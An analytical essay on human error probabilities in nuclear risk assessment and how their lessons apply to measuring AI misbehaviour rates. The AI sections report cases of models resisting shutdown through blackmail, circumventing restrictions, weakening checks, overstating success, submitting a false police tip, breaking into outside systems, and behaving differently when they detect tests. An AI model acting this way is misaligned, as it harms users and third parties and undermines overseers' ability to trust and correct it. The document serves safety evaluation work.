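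The three shift supervisors whom the researchers asked all ranked the four actions in the same order of difficulty, and most teams' HEPs roughly matched it. The usual mistake was to reverse the two hardest actions. Every team gave the standard accident its lowest HEP, but these estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, thought analysts lacked a common view of what the HEP should be under generally good conditions. The successes of three crews were too few to show which estimate was right.

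Teams using the same method usually got HEPs within about a factor of ten of each other. The spread across all nine was wider, but two or three estimates normally span a smaller range than nine even if the method makes no difference. Some of the agreement was also coincidental. The two ASEP teams agreed on the crews' stress and the kind of task, yet one got HEPs for carrying out the actions that were about ten times higher because it used THERP's tables and counted more steps. For the hardest action, the same two teams formed different impressions from the interviews of how well training had prepared the crews.

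Such differences matter to a plant owner even when the totals agree. A team that attributes most of an HEP to misunderstanding the accident will recommend different improvements from a team that attributes it to slips in operating the controls. The NRC found disagreements of this kind between analysts using the same method, and found them with several methods. It traced them to analysts' choices about how to divide a task, how long each step takes and when to allow for recovery, which the methods' instructions often leave open.

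The nine teams disagreed less than the teams at Halden. Liao and colleagues suggest that some analysts had learned from the earlier study, that they knew American crews better, and that the plant visits helped. The study could not separate these causes, and four crews and four observed actions were too few to establish which method was best.

### Counting errors in routine training

After the Halden study, the NRC and EPRI set out to combine the strengths of existing methods in a new one, IDHEAS, from which the NRC later developed IDHEAS-ECA. John Wreathall, a consultant, told the NRC's commissioners at the *Briefing on Human Reliability Program Activities and Analyses* (2014) that Britain's safety regulator had identified more than 50 methods in use in 2009.

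The larger change has been in the data. The NRC worked with the South Texas Project to develop SACADA, a database in which instructors record how crews perform during regular simulator training. Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX, a procedure for extracting errors from simulator records along with the number of opportunities for each, a count that Swain and Guttmann had lacked. IDHEAS-DATA is the NRC's collection of the data behind IDHEAS-ECA, from nuclear simulators and many other sources.

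Routine training produces far more data than a special experiment, especially on simple steps. If crews read 30 instruments in each of 100 training sessions and make no errors in the 3,000 readings, researchers can put the HEP for a reading below about 0.001. If crews perform an action only once per session, researchers can put its HEP only below about 0.03, even after 100 successes. The readings are also not fully independent, since one careless operator may make several of the mistakes.

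These data should therefore narrow the uncertainty most for simple, frequent steps. They help less with misunderstandings of rare accidents, which accounted for many of the crew failures at Halden. Analysts still have to decide how to combine the steps into one HEP, and how far data from training or another industry apply to a real emergency. Radziszewski and Sakurahara's narrow ranges for IDHEAS-ECA came from invented records, so they show what such data might achieve. Researchers would have to repeat a blind comparison with crews to learn whether the new data make predictions more accurate.

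Plants still have to choose a method. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), who work at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland, examined how its core damage frequency changes when analysts use THERP or HCR/ORE, a later relative of HCR, for the thinking part of selected operator actions. Both methods are older than SACADA, HuREX and IDHEAS-DATA.

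## Did the devices, and not sound theory, make the estimates usable?

The tests against crews gave little reason to trust individual HEPs, yet regulators and plant owners have used HEPs for decades. One possible explanation is that devices such as screening values and sensitivity studies made up for the lack of a sound theory of human error. It depends on four claims:

- The theory behind the HEPs was weak.
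- Regulators and owners used the HEPs in real decisions.
- The devices kept mistakes in the HEPs from changing those decisions.
- Nothing else explains how such poor numbers could be useful.

Good evidence supports the claims about theory and use. The devices protected some decisions but not others, and factors besides the devices also contributed a lot.

### How weak the theory was

Practitioners acknowledged that the theory was weak. In their LaSalle report, Wong and colleagues called the theoretical basis for HEPs "not well developed". Swain reviewed the field in 1990 and listed its shortcomings, among them scarce data, little proof that the estimates were accurate, and unrealistic assumptions about psychology in some methods. That year Ed Dougherty, an American risk analyst, used a journal editorial to call for a second generation of methods. In *Context and human reliability analysis*,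 Dougherty (1993) complained that hardly anyone had listened, and he explained what was wrong with the two most popular approaches.

THERP assumes that an analyst can work out the reliability of a task from the reliability of its steps, but it has no rule for when to stop dividing the task. If each step has an HEP of 0.003, an analyst who counts five steps gets 0.015 for the whole task, and one who counts fifteen gets 0.044.

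With methods such as HCR, analysts instead read the HEP from a curve of how long crews take to respond. If response times are lognormal with a median of 4 minutes, the chance that a crew has not responded after an hour is about 4 in 10,000 when σ is 0.8 and about 3 in a million when σ is 0.6. With data from fourteen crews, the number at Halden, analysts could barely tell these two values of σ apart. Dougherty noted that analysts dealt with the implausibly small results by cutting off the curve. One refused to go below 0.00001, and he and a colleague often gave no credit for time beyond an hour or two. Dougherty also thought it unclear when to start the clock. For example, operators know from training that the tank feeding the pumps will run low after a pipe break, so they expect the alarm that tells them to switch to recirculated water.

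In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) asked whether analysts can predict unsafe actions and their likelihood, and wrote that "the short answer is yes". They believed that analysts could identify the conditions that make errors likely and assign reasonable probabilities to the errors. But they conceded that there was too little experience to calibrate the methods, and they were not sure that behavioural science would ever supply a model good enough for calculating HEPs. They compared an HEP to the probability that a coin lands heads, which is useful even though nobody can predict the next toss. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that analysts cannot check an HEP for a crew in a rare accident by repeated trials, as they could with a coin.

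Boring defends THERP on different grounds. He points out that Swain and Guttmann did discuss thinking, circumstances and wrong actions, and that analysts still use THERP successfully while some newer methods that draw more on psychology get little use. THERP's continued use shows that it is practical, but not that it is accurate.

The weakness matters most when operators have to work out what is happening. Experimenters can count how often people misread a dial, so an HEP for that error needs little theory. Analysts had few counts of operators misunderstanding an accident, and no accepted model of how it happens. In the foreword to the papers from a 2005 workshop, the NRC still wrote that analysts used "considerable judgment" because they lacked objective data.

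### What the numbers decided

Boring describes the final THERP handbook as a cornerstone of the NRC's risk-informed decisions and cites a review that counted 39 methods by 2009. HEPs helped set the preliminary grade at Nine Mile Point. They also help categorise licence changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174 and affect how owners sort equipment under section 50.69.

In these cases, though, the HEP was one input among several. At Nine Mile Point, for example, the owner's further evidence led the NRC to change the grade. The largest changes to operators' work came from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, not from HEPs. The NRC and the industry then rewrote the emergency procedures so that crews could respond to pressures, temperatures and water levels without first diagnosing an accident. They also reviewed the layout of control rooms and made more use of simulators.

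People used human error probabilities in real decisions, mostly to rank problems, sort equipment and judge modest changes. Errors in the estimates matter less for these uses than for deciding whether a plant is safe enough to run.

### What the devices protected

The devices do four different jobs, and each job depends on a condition.

| What the device does | Examples | When it works | A case where it did not |
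|---|---|---|---|
| Removes numbers that cannot matter | Setting an HEP to 1; dropping errors of low importance | The rest of the model is right | At LaSalle, screening removed errors that nobody could test later |
| Sets a limit | Screening values below 1; joint HEP floors | The true value lies on the safe side of the limit | All seven crews at Halden failed at an action for which 0.1 would have been too low |
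| Shows the uncertainty | Error factors; sensitivity studies | The range is wide enough and someone acts on it | The error bounds in WASH-1400 were too narrow |
| Avoids the need for an accurate HEP | Comparisons; changes that affect only hardware | Both sides share the same bias, or no HEP enters the decision | A machine replaces an operator on one side of the comparison |

To set any range, or any limit below 1, the analyst has to use the same thin evidence that produced the HEP to judge how wrong it could be. This is easier than getting the HEP right, and it is often enough. An owner can safely rank H1 above H4 in the imaginary plant without knowing either to within a factor of ten. But when analysts overlook what makes an action hard, their ranges will be wrong as well as their estimates.

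One device can also make another less effective. Oconee's model included 44 errors in calibrating instruments, most of them errors of commission. Screening had removed all such errors from the LaSalle model, so the later sensitivity study could not vary them. Each step was reasonable, but the results did not show that these errors had been left out.

Screening may also remove errors that are small individually but matter in combination. *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, a 2002 study from Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, supports this. It found 270 human errors in 37 events at American plants, with at least two in every event and four or more on average. About 81% were latent errors, made earlier in design, maintenance or management, that had no effect until something else went wrong. *The contribution of latent human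 failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) had found the same pattern in major disasters, where many causes combined and none would have been enough alone.

At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in 1996, ice formed in the cooling water intake. Seven errors, including a poorly designed warming line and a failure to act on industry warnings, contributed to the initial upset and to twelve equipment failures across five systems in the PRA model. The researchers calculated that the event raised the probability of core damage by 0.0052, more than any other event they studied.

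The sample exaggerates the role of people, because the researchers chose well-documented events in which human performance was likely to matter. The PRA also includes most latent errors indirectly, since the failure rates of pumps and valves come from records of real failures, whatever caused them. The total risk therefore reflects more human error than the model lists. However, separate failure rates for each pump do not account for one set of mistakes disabling pumps in several systems at once. A joint HEP floor does not help, because it applies only to errors that the model lists as human errors.

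### What else made the numbers usable

The estimates were usable partly because of how the plants were designed. If the operators in the imaginary plant always failed to find other water, sequence A would still happen only once in 10,000 years, because the backup pumps nearly always work. Engineers had built this protection into reactors before anyone calculated an HEP. Not every sequence has this protection. In sequence B, only the operators can keep a leak from damaging the core, and if they always failed, the accident would happen once in 100 years.

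An underestimated HEP also does less damage because of rules that do not depend on a PSA, such as the fixed list of accidents that designers must assume and the requirement for several layers of protection. The evidence for some of these rules was no better than the evidence for HEPs. Dougherty wrote in 1993 that the improvements to control rooms and procedures had cost millions of dollars per plant, and that nobody had shown that any of them made plants safer or operators more reliable.

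Estimating an HEP can be useful even if the result is wrong. To choose a value, the analyst has to ask what the crew will see, how long it has and what its procedure requires. Forester and colleagues argue that a high HEP reflects particular bad conditions, which the owner can improve, and the more detailed analyses at Halden often identified such conditions. An owner could have found them without the number, but the number gave analysts a reason to look and a way to decide where to look first.

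The examination results for ASEP and the combined ranking at Halden showed that the HEPs also had some predictive value, so they must have had some connection to operators' performance.

A PSA cannot produce a total without a probability for every human error it includes. According to Forester and colleagues, the WASH-1400 team found neither a ready method nor experts willing to answer some of its questions, such as how likely operators were to forget to switch to recirculated water, but it supplied probabilities anyway. The need for a value explains why people produced HEPs and kept using them, but it does not show that the HEPs were any good, and PSA would have had this need without the devices.

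The devices alone therefore do not explain the use of HEPs. Analysts used them to identify which HEPs the plant's other protections had made harmless. Where there were few such protections, as in sequence B, the devices could show that a decision depended on an HEP but could not provide a better estimate of it.

### Three Mile Island

All the devices apply only to errors already in the model. The decisive error in the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 was missing from the models of the time.

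The accident began when the normal supply of water to the steam generators stopped. An earlier mistake had disabled the emergency supply. Pressure in the reactor rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened and then failed to close, letting reactor water escape. The high-pressure pumps started as designed and began to replace the lost water. About four minutes into the accident, the operators cut them back.

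They did this because a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and they were afraid of filling it completely. The level was misleading because the reactor was losing water through the open valve. Dougherty notes that a completely full pressurizer was more serious on a nuclear submarine than at a power plant. Seven significant signals had arrived within 28 seconds of the valve opening. One operator recalled that for the first ten minutes after the alarms sounded, he did not know whether he was alone in the control room. Nobody blocked the leak until two hours and 22 minutes after the start.

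Early PSAs estimated how likely operators were to fail to do something the plant needed, so they assigned no probability to operators switching off working equipment. Suppose that in the imaginary plant, operators wrongly switch off the backup pumps once in every 1,000 times that the normal water supply stops and the pumps start. They would believe the reactor had enough water, so suppose they then fail to line up another source half the time. This added sequence would have a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5e-5 per year, ten times the plant's original total.

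No screening value, error factor or floor would have revealed the missing sequence. A sensitivity study might, by luck, have raised the total enough to cover its risk. Multiplying the four original HEPs by ten gives a total of 1.1e-4, which is higher than the corrected model's 5.5e-5. But the calculation doesn't show whether the increase is large enough, and nearly 90% of the inflated total comes from sequence B, so the owner would train crews for the wrong actions.

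### Looking for the missing errors

Analysts knew about this gap and were slow to fill it. Dougherty called errors of commission a recognised omission from the assessments that American plant owners carried out after 1988. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) argued in *INTENT* that most PRAs seriously underestimated the human contribution to failures because they left out decision errors. THERP covered some wrong actions, such as turning the wrong switch in a row, but not cases where operators turned the switch they intended for a mistaken reason.

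Gertman and colleagues searched a US data bank of nuclear failure rates and found none for such errors. Another researcher had proposed a rule of thumb in which a wrong action is a tenth as likely as an omission, and a deliberate wrong action a tenth as likely again. If the HEP for an omission is 0.003, the rule gives 0.00003 for a deliberate wrong action. Gertman and colleagues thought it very unlikely that so many different errors had the same rate. They wanted to use SLIM, but it needs two similar tasks with known failure rates for calibration, and they could not find any. Instead, they listed 20 errors, drawn partly from more than 250 plant event reports, and asked seven specialists to estimate the HEP of each under the best and worst conditions.

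| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a procedure when the result could be catastrophic | 0.00006 | 0.075 |
| Treating the less serious of two faults | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
| Making the right diagnosis but responding wrongly | 0.0039 | 0.22 |

The rule of thumb's 0.00003 is below the best case for each of the 20 errors. INTENT gave analysts values they had lacked, but these were also expert judgments with wide ranges. Analysts still had to work out which of the errors might happen in a particular accident.

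ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) was the NRC's attempt to help with that step. The analyst looks for plant conditions in which a harmful action would seem right to a sensible operator, estimates how often those conditions occur, and estimates how likely the action is when they do. At Three Mile Island, the conditions would include the open valve and the misleading level reading. The approach directs attention to the combination of plant and crew that has led to the serious accidents.

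In November 1999 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) presented ATHEANA to a subcommittee of its independent advisers. In the transcript, the NRC's *Human Factors* (1999), one adviser, Dana Powers, said that every developer of such a method promises realism, and asked how he could tell that this one was more realistic than those used for weapons many years before. A staff member answered that it should be able to reproduce real catastrophic accidents, though he avoided the word "predict". This is a weak test, because an analyst who already knows how an accident happened can usually find conditions that explain it. George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee, praised the attention to plant conditions but called the chapter on calculating probabilities a disappointment. In later versions, experts judged how likely the mistake was in the given conditions, so the method had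 become better at finding errors but not much better at estimating their probabilities.

### Critics and defenders

Some critics doubt that better methods would solve the problem. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failures in plants like Three Mile Island combine in ways nobody can foresee, which would mean that no list of errors can ever be complete. The Three Mile Island accident only partly supports him, because WASH-1400 had ranked this type of accident first at a similar reactor, though it did not foresee what the operators would do. A PSA can therefore warn usefully of a type of accident even if it misses the error that causes one.

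Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, came to doubt that "human error" is a clear enough category to have a probability. An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985 illustrates the problem. The plant lost all the water to its steam generators, and the operators put off an emergency cooling step that their procedure required because they expected to restore the water, which they did. The NRC kept the plant shut for 14 months, and the owner later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. Dougherty judged their action unsafe but not an error. An analyst who had counted it as a failure would have raised the HEP because of a decision that turned out well. The category has unclear boundaries, but some actions clearly belong in it. In the same event, an operator pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut off the steam generators' emergency water.

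French et al. (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, take a milder position. They found that no method yet combined everything known about individuals, teams and organisations in an overall risk assessment, and they regarded this as work still to be done.

John Downer, who studies how experts assess dangerous technologies, goes furthest in his 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, arguing that tests and calculations cannot establish the extreme reliability that reactors need. He attributes the reliability of airliners to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous number of flights, and reactors have no comparable record. His argument applies directly to an absolute frequency such as "5.0e-6 per year" but has much less force against a ranking of two valves in the same system.

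Apostolakis defends the uses that do not depend on such a statement. In a 2004 article, *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, he included human errors during accidents among the things that risk assessments handled poorly. But he valued the assessments, provided that nobody based a decision on their results alone, because they cover thousands of accident scenarios together and have revealed weaknesses that designers had missed. That answers Downer only if the other grounds for the decision do not come from the PSA. New reactors licensed under Part 53 will test this, because those rules give the PSA a central role.

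## What estimates of AI propensity exist and how uncertain they are

Companies that release AI models now want a number much like an HEP. The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, and many work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software. An agent with access to a company's files could delete them, or report a job as finished when it is not. The developer wants to know before release how often such errors will happen.

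### Capability, propensity and the safety case

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model may know how to help somebody develop a bioweapon and still refuse. For a safety assessment, propensity means how likely the model is to behave in a given harmful way in given circumstances. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction, and counts a test as a safety evaluation only if it measures the propensity to cause or contribute to harm. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

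A single success can show that a model has a capability, but a propensity is a rate. Measuring it takes many trials, and the result depends on the circumstances the tester chose.

Some researchers treat propensity as a trait, as psychologists treat personality. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends a standard statistical model of ability to tendencies such as risk aversion. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper limit for the trait, and places the AI model on a scale from −3 to +3. This score may help predict how the AI model will do on other tasks, but it is not the probability of a harmful act.

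Such a probability can be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can rest on the model being unable to cause the harm, on safeguards that would stop it, or on the model being very unlikely to attempt it. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its later report on Claude Mythos Preview describes how a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on inability, and the safety case depends more on the model having a low propensity to attempt harm.

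Evidence for a low propensity is hard to get. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of measuring propensities "nascent" and says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. Developers often discover unexpected propensities only after release.

### What the rate counts

A human error probability (HEP) is a probability per opportunity, but published rates for AI models are measured in several different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1 task out of 10,000 an agent comes across a password it has no permission to use, and that it uses the password 30% of the time. The same model then has a rate of 0.3 per opportunity, a rate of 0.00003 per task, and a 95% chance of using such a password at least once in a deployment of 100,000 tasks.

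A PSA separates the frequency of a situation from the probability that the crew fails in it. A rate per task multiplies the two, so it changes when customers give the model different work, even if the model stays the same.

### Scenario tests and audits

In a scenario test, researchers invent a situation in which a model could do something harmful, run it many times and count how often the model does so. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company whose emails revealed an executive's affair and suggested that the model would be shut down. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96% of the tests. The researchers had designed the scenario to draw out this behaviour, and one of them said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, in a remark reposted by Simon Willison (2026). The 96% is a rate per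 run of an extreme scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

Scenario tests are more useful for comparing models. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored models in four areas, including cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found that general ability was a poor guide to propensity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on ability, but Gemini's propensity score was one of the highest, while Claude's was much lower than most. Coverage is uneven, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a code-writing model, includes only one propensity test, which measures whether the model contradicts what it has learned.

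An automated audit tests more situations. One AI model improvises from a short description, playing the users and software that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the transcripts. This gives the share of transcripts that show a behaviour, but the auditors still choose the descriptions.

### Rates from real use

Automated monitors can count misbehaviour while a model is at work. Anthropic's monitors found that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Claude Mythos Preview's completions (single outputs) circumvented a restriction and fewer than 2 in a million were clearly dishonest. These figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, unofficial notes on the model's system card, which is the developer's report on the model and its tests. If a coding session takes 200 completions, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per completion amounts to about 2% per session.

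*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge with a written rubric to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organisation independent of the model developers. The table gives the share of sessions with severe misbehaviour.

| Behaviour | Public collection of sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks on its work without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
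| Overstating its success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The values in the second column are a small fraction of those in the first, although the judge and the rubric were the same. The users and their work differed, and sessions were not randomly assigned to models, so we can't tell from these data how much of the gap comes from the models. A developer with only one column would have a precise estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more for somebody else's users.

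Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes individual cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. In another case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

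Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form while working through example tasks it had generated for randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An evaluator has to decide whether to blame the model or the instructions, and the estimated rate of such behavior depends on that decision. To estimate that rate, Anthropic would also need to know how often its models encountered a similar form and did not submit it.

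### Forecasts before release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model answer instead. An AI grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the results with their predictions.

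The predictions for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real rates were examined. Most fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. Where a rate had changed by at least half since the previous model, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7. But over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming no change.

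The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error. They traced most of it to differences between the simulated software and the real software, which they think they can fix. Without those differences, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

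The method also depends on sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

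(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. By the same formula, analysts would need 3,000 successes in a row to show that an HEP is no higher than 0.001.

A model with a failure rate equal to this bound would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires 3 million trials without a failure. The bound holds only for the model version, instructions and mix of tasks in the test, and only if the trials are independent and the grader catches every failure.

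If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the 10,000 trials are 500 runs of each of 20 scenarios, and the model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, the tester in effect has 20 trials, and the bound rises to about 14%. And if the model always misbehaves under some condition that arises in 1 task out of 50,000, a test of 10,000 representative tasks has an 82% chance of missing that condition.

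### Extrapolating to rare events

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from trials without a failure. A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer.

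They then look only at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability is usually higher in a larger set of queries. They found that its logarithm shrinks towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows this with invented numbers, using a factor of two thirds.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Its base-10 logarithm | Basis |
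|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | −6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | −4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | −2.7 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | −1.8 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behavior, but a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to probably include one that produces it about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They compared their method, which extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities, with fitting a lognormal curve to the negative logarithms of all the probabilities. In forecasts of how often especially dangerous queries would occur, the lognormal was typically wrong by a factor of thousands, and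 their method by a factor of 6 or 7. The choice of distribution matters a great deal this far out in the tail, although Swain and Guttmann thought it hardly mattered for HEPs.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They concede that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it does in more open situations. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users start asking for different things. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day.

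### Why a rate may not carry over

An AI propensity rate measured in a test may be wrong for real use, just as a human error probability taken from one task may be wrong for another.

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic wrote in September that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested the models in an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. When it later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Anthropic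 calls representative alignment testing an open research problem.

Newer models did better in the same reconstruction, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 taking such actions about 30% of the time. A rate measured on one version can therefore be badly out of date for the next. Williams and colleagues found that rates also change after release. The typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

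Models can also tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. In the system card, which Willison quotes, the company wrote that it did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

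*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. A tester therefore cannot assume that models behave better when they recognise a test, and simply raise the measured rate of misbehaviour to compensate.

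Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic's latest system card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

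Training can also lower a test score more than it lowers the propensity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct across three scenario tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
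| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the model advises users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same test score but are not equally safe. In separate automated audits, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct, and the model that had learned from giving advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. To interpret a rate near zero, readers therefore need to know whether the developer trained the model on similar tests. The AI's name in the scenario can also change the rate, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when it was called something other than Claude.

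## Applying the devices to AI propensity

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows directly from PSA. It gives assessors a workbook for estimating how much harm an AI system might do and how likely the harm is. The assessor describes a chain of events leading from a feature of the system to the harm, estimates the likelihood of each step, and places the result in one of nine bands. Most of the bands span a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for something that has never happened would look more precise than it is.

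The bands do not stop uncertainty from growing when the assessor multiplies steps together. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product lies between 1e-6 and 1e-3, which covers three bands. When assessors disagree, the workbook keeps the highest estimate remaining after discussion, so it errs towards caution, as a screening value does. The summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios and does not add up their risks. A hundred scenarios in one band therefore get the same rating as a single scenario in that band, though a separate table shows how many there are.

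*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to a modern PSA. Experts give each input a most likely value and a range, and a Monte Carlo calculation combines them. Murray and colleagues have mainly studied people who use AI for cyberattacks, so they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. This does not require the probability that an AI model will misbehave on its own.

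The risk reports that AI developers publish depend on the probability that a model attempts a harmful action. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, separates this risk from the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. A PSA would estimate both probabilities and multiply them. Anthropic gives no number for either and rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

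### Multiplying a propensity by a safeguard

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a developer has tested an agent 10,000 times without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3e-4 on its rate of misbehaviour. In real use the agent will have 10 million opportunities to misbehave. A separate safeguard, such as a program that blocks dangerous commands, fails to stop one attempt in 10,000. If the safeguard fails independently of the agent, the expected number of harmful events is at most

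10,000,000 × 0.0003 × 0.0001 = 0.3.

If the expected number of harmful events is 0.3, the chance of at least one is about 26%. The next table replaces the independent safeguard with THERP's five levels of dependence, treating the agent's misbehaviour as the first failure and the safeguard's failure as the second.

| Dependence | Chance that the safeguard fails when the agent misbehaves | Expected harmful events |
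|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Low | 0.050 | 150 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 430 |
| High | 0.50 | 1,500 |
| Complete | 1 | 3,000 |

Nobody has shown that these formulas fit AI models, but they show how much the low figure depends on assuming independence. A tenfold error in the propensity bound would change the answer tenfold, while assuming even low dependence raises it 500-fold.

Some dependence between the AI's misbehavior and the safeguard's failure is likely. If the safeguard is a second AI model with similar training, it may share the first model's mistaken idea of what is allowed. An agent that misbehaves only where it expects nobody to check would also choose the cases where the safeguard is weakest.

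Safeguards can also stop working for long periods without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A blog post on the same disclosure, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), traces this to a setting meant for internal testing, which disabled both the filters and the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

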